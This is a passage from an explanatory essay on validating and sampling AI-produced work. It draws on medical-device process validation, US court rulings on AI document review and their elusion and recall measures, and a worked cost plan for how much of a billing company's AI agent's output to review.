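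According to MedDeviceGuide, an industry website, the clause requires evidence of criteria for approving the process, approved equipment, qualified staff, set methods, records and rules for revalidation. The manufacturer must also validate the software it uses in production. Partial inspection needs a justification too. ECA Academy's *Validation vs. Verification of Medical Devices* describes a warning letter in which the FDA criticised a manufacturer for giving no rationale for its sampling plan and asked it to review every process that it did not fully verify.

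An AI system that approved seals from photographs would presumably count as production software under the clause. No published case yet seems to show what evidence regulators would accept for such a system. The FDA's advance plans for changing AI-enabled devices, described earlier, are the closest recent application, but they cover AI inside the product rather than AI that helps to make it.

### Legal review: sample what the machine discards

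In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents the other side has properly requested, which lawyers call responsive. A large case can involve millions of files, so for more than a decade lawyers have used software to sort them, which they call technology-assisted review. Nobody reads most of the documents the software discards.

A lawyer must sign the response to certify that it is complete and correct as far as a reasonable inquiry can show, but no rule states exactly when software may replace a human reader. Checking a random sample of the discarded documents helps support that certification. The share of discarded documents that are responsive, called elusion, corresponds to the defect rate among outputs that a company releases unread.

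In U.S. District Court, N.D. Illinois' *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), a dispute over drug prices, the parties had agreed to find documents by keyword. The judge approved a random check of the documents that contained none of the keywords, with 95% confidence and a margin of error of 2 percentage points. For a large collection, the usual formula gives the sample size, assuming the worst case in which half the documents are responsive:

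n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.02² ≈ 2,401

The judge considered this reasonable and proportionate. The case was large, and the defendant had offered no evidence that the check would be expensive.

Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, ordered a more thorough check. If a party used software, an expert had to examine 3,000 documents without knowing which group each came from: 500 that the review had marked responsive, 500 that people had rejected and 2,000 that the software had discarded. The parties then estimated recall, the share of all responsive documents that the review had found, which is equivalent to the detection probability. The order described recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review. It applied the same kind of check to reviews done entirely by people.

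#### Generative AI makes the final decision

In June 2026, a federal court considered a document review in which generative AI made the final decisions. LinkedIn, the defendant in an antitrust case, had narrowed its files with 25 search strings and then used Relativity aiR on the remaining 204,444 documents. People checked samples from each category (ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*). The judge treated the tool like older review software. She refused to make LinkedIn disclose its elusion estimates because the plaintiffs had not identified a specific gap in what it handed over (Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026)).

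DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) calls this the first federal decision to accept generative AI in that role. But the plaintiffs had not challenged LinkedIn's use of AI for the final decisions, so the judge didn't have to rule on whether it was good enough. The order also doesn't bind other courts. ComplexDiscovery points out that only the party holding the discarded documents can measure elusion, so the other side has to find a gap before it can see the figures that might reveal one.

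Other cases have gone further. Two days later, another judge in the same district ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of the training documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026), in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*). In July, the parties in a case against the chip company Cerebras agreed on detailed terms for AI review (eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026)). They must disclose all prompts, report any changes to them within three business days, and check a sample of the documents that the AI discards, using the same confidence level and margin of error as in the Rockford case. They expect elusion of at most 3%, a figure they agreed on for this case rather than a general rule.

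An AI tool can meet a 3% limit on elusion and still miss many responsive documents. Suppose it discards 180,000 documents, and 3% of them, or 5,400, are responsive. If the tool correctly kept 18,000 responsive documents, it found 77% of the total. If it kept only 3,600, it found 40%. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, gives an example in which elusion is just 0.67% but recall is about 67%. Even after lawyers have read 1,500 discarded documents, the true recall in that example could be from 41% to 83%. Three of the paper's five authors work for Relativity, which sells the tool that LinkedIn used, but their warning is about figures that could make such tools look better than they are.

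### A plan for two kinds of work

The aviation and medical rules require anyone who stops checking outputs to produce evidence about the process. In legal practice, reviewers also check a random sample of the material nobody read. The billing company can combine these approaches.

Suppose the company's agent takes on two more monthly jobs. Class A is 10,000 summaries of customer support tickets, and class B is 40 database migrations, which move customer data into a new structure. The company has qualified the procedure by showing with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%, which takes at least 299 correct outputs in a row.

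Each class needs its own trial. If the company drew 299 tasks at random from both classes together, only about one would be a migration, so the company would learn almost nothing about migrations.

By Deming's rule, full review pays when the error rate is higher than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an escaped error. That assumes reviewers find every defect. If they find only a share d, each review prevents less damage, and the threshold rises to

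review cost / (d × cost of an escaped error)

| | A: ticket summaries | B: database migrations |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs a month | 10,000 | 40 |
| Cost of one review | $2 | $200 |
| Cost of one escaped error | $50 | $50,000 |
| Full review pays above, if reviewers find every defect | 4% | 0.4% |
| Full review pays above, if reviewers find 60% | 6.7% | 0.67% |

The trial supports a claim that the rate is below 1%, but doesn't show how far below. A cautious company can therefore plan as if it were exactly 1%. At that rate, reviewing every summary would waste money and reviewing every migration would save it. The company reviews all 40 migrations and a random 60 summaries a week. With 60% detection, the expected monthly costs of reviews and escaped errors are:

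| Plan | Class A | Class B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $5,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| Review everything | $22,000 | $16,000 | $38,000 |
| Sample A, review all of B | $5,440 | $16,000 | $21,440 |

#### How firm the decision on migrations is

The case for reviewing every migration rests on a cautious defect rate of 1%. If the true rate is 0.5%, full review costs $8,000 a month and prevents only $6,000 of losses on average. A company that could easily absorb a $50,000 loss might reasonably stop reviewing every migration, but it would first need evidence that the rate is below 0.67%. To provide it, reviewers who find 60% of defects would have to check 748 migrations in a row without finding a defect, which would take almost 19 months.

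Improving the review would help sooner. If engineers rehearsed each migration on a copy of the database and found 90% of errors instead of 60%, expected losses from missed errors would fall from $8,000 to $2,000 a month at an error rate of 1%. The company could then pay up to $350 per review, instead of $200, without increasing the combined cost of reviews and expected losses.

#### What 60 summaries a week can reveal

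The weekly sample costs about $520 a month. This is how often it would contain at least one defect that reviewers notice:

| True error rate in class A | If reviewers notice every defect | If reviewers notice 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% of weeks | 30% |
| 2% | 70% | 52% |
| 5% | 95% | 84% |

The sample is good at detecting a sudden jump in the defect rate to 5%, but much weaker at detecting a rise to 2%. Over four weeks, reviewers who catch every defect in the sample would find about five on average at a 2% rate and between two and three at 1%, so it could take months to tell the two rates apart.

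The company can tolerate this weakness for class A. A rise to 2% would cost it another $5,000 a month, but full review would still cost far more than it saved. The weakness matters more if the company has promised its customers an error rate below 1%, because it then needs a larger sample regardless of Deming's rule.

A clean week also doesn't extend the qualification, so a change to the model or another essential variable still calls for a new trial.

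### Work that no inspection can check

Suppose the company also wants its agent to close fraud warnings that look harmless. If the agent closes a warning about real fraud, the file looks like the others, and the fraudster won't report the mistake. Work like this, whose defects no available inspection can find, is class C. Because d is zero, full review is never worth doing, however high the error rate or the loss.

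Qualification doesn't solve the problem, because experts would have to recognise the agent's mistakes in the trial. A device maker can pull sealed pouches open during validation, which it can't do to the pouches it sells, but class C has no equivalent test. Makers of sterile medicines can rely on process records because measured kill rates connect those records to results. The company would need something similar to rely on its own records.

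The company can cap its losses by restricting the task, as it might when defects are rare but costly. For example, it could let the agent close only warnings about payments under $20, up to a total of $5,000 a month, and have the payment system enforce both limits.

Where possible, it is better to make the work checkable. The company could require the agent to ask the customer about each suspicious payment and attach the reply before it closes the warning. A reviewer can then check that the reply exists, came from the customer and refers to the right payment. Because the decision now rests on a fact the reviewer can check instead of an uncheckable judgement, the task is no longer in class C, and the company can qualify and sample it like any other. A person would still need to handle cases where the customer doesn't reply, and a few customers might confirm a payment by mistake.

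If neither approach works, the company should not delegate the task to an agent. Giving it to a person doesn't make the mistakes visible, so the company needs some other reason to trust that person's judgement, such as years of dealing with the same customers. A person is also less likely than an agent to repeat the same mistake thousands of times.

### What happens after a defect

In the Broiler Chicken case, if the sample showed that the review had missed a substantial number of important documents, the review had to continue and the parties had to repeat the validation. The billing company needs a similar rule, because without one its weekly sample will produce little more than a list of corrected summaries.

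Suppose a reviewer finds a summary that leaves out a customer's threat to cancel. The threat was on page 12 of an attachment.

1. The reviewer corrects the summary and records the agent's version, the ticket and what went wrong.
2. Engineers review another 240 random summaries from the same week, which costs $480. They also look at tickets that share the suspected cause, in this case long attachments.
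3. They look for the cause. If the agent's tool cuts attachments off after ten pages, the fault lies in the procedure and will affect every long attachment.
4. They send tickets with long attachments to people, correct the tool and requalify the procedure.
5. They add long attachments to the automatic tests and to the defects they plant to measure detection.

The company also needs a rule for responding to defects in the 240 extra summaries, because some will turn up even when the agent is performing as expected. It could suspend the procedure if engineers find five or more. If engineers notice 60% of defects, this rule would suspend the procedure about 2% of the time at an error rate of 1%, and 85% of the time at 5%. At a rate of 1%, the extra checks would add about $630 a month to the plan, but the plan would still cost less than reviewing nothing.

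Engineers should count the randomly chosen summaries separately from those chosen for their long attachments, because combining the two would make the agent look far worse than it is.

Requalification for class A costs $598 in reviewers' time (299 summaries at $2 each), which is cheap enough to repeat whenever the procedure changes. The same trial for migrations would cost $59,800, plus the work of finding 299 suitable past migrations, so the company would probably fall back on full review while it gathered evidence.

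Findings in one class can matter to the other. If both jobs use the same tool for reading files, a fault that shortens attachments could also shorten a list of database tables. If reviewers find two defective migrations in a month, the company should doubt its qualification. If the error rate were 1% and reviewers caught 60% of defects, they would find two or more in only about 2% of months.

Sometimes the cause is unclear instructions for the reviewers. Ahmadia and colleagues advise lawyers to check whether disagreements come from vague criteria, poor training or ambiguous documents. If two engineers can't agree whether a summary should mention a threat to cancel, changing the agent won't help until the company decides.

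### The case against layering

More layers of assurance don't necessarily make work safer. They cost money, they can give people confidence in work that nobody examined properly, and they may all miss the same defects.

#### Cost

Each layer reduces the losses that the next one can prevent. If the agent made errors in 4% of migrations, full review would prevent $48,000 of losses a month at a cost of $8,000. At 1%, the same review prevents $12,000. If the company improved the agent until the rate was 0.3%, review would prevent only $3,600, which is less than it costs.

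Qualification has the same problem when full review follows it. Spending $59,800 on a trial makes sense if it leads the company to reject a procedure with a 4% error rate in favour of one with 1%. Even with full review in both cases, the switch would save $24,000 a month in escaped errors and recover the cost of the trial in two and a half months. But if the trial only confirms that a procedure is good, and engineers still review every migration, the company has spent a lot of money only on reassurance. It could instead skip the formal trial for class B and use the monthly reviews as its evidence.

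#### Paperwork and false assurance

A signed record can make people less careful without making the work better. The heat treatment of the French steam generators had passed a qualification that failed to reveal the defect. The medical rule has existed for decades, yet FDA inspectors cited inadequate process validation 86 times in 2022, according to RAPS's *The Medical Device Validation Handbook*. These citations show that a duty to validate doesn't ensure good validation, though they don't show how many firms validate properly.

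Statistics can have the same effect as paperwork. In *Legalweek’s GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*, Cameron (2026) objects to a mock trial at a legal conference in which the judge accepted AI document review on the basis of its recall and precision. Precision is the share of the documents the AI selected that are responsive. Cameron is right that such figures are not enough on their own, since they depend on who judged the sample and which documents it came from. But reviewing without measurement is worse. Ahmadia and colleagues recount a 1985 study in which experienced legal staff believed their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the responsive documents, when they had found about 20%.

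#### Layers with the same blind spot

The order in the Broiler Chicken case assumes that the collection of documents is complete. If lawyers first narrow the files by keyword, the later check covers only the files that contain a keyword. Suppose a company has 10,000 responsive documents, and 4,000 of them contain none of the keywords. An AI tool then finds 90% of the other 6,000, or 5,400. A perfect validation of the tool would measure its recall as 90%, but the company would have found only 54% of the documents it had to produce. Adding a second AI reviewer, or drawing a larger sample from the same 6,000, would not reveal that the keywords had missed responsive documents. The Rockford check would, because it samples the documents that the keywords excluded.

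The billing company could make the same mistake by letting one engineer write the agent's instructions, choose the trial tasks and draw up the reviewers' checklist. If that engineer forgets refunds, all three layers will leave them out. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend separating such roles. They say the person who writes the AI's prompt should not judge the documents used to test it, and reviewers should make their first judgement without knowing the AI's answer.

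They also recommend checking the combination as a whole. When lawyers use several review methods on different groups of documents, the final check should be one random sample across the entire collection. Similarly, the billing company should sample work that has passed every layer and give it to someone who didn't help design any of them. That person should start from the customer's original request, because the mistake may have begun in the agent's instructions.
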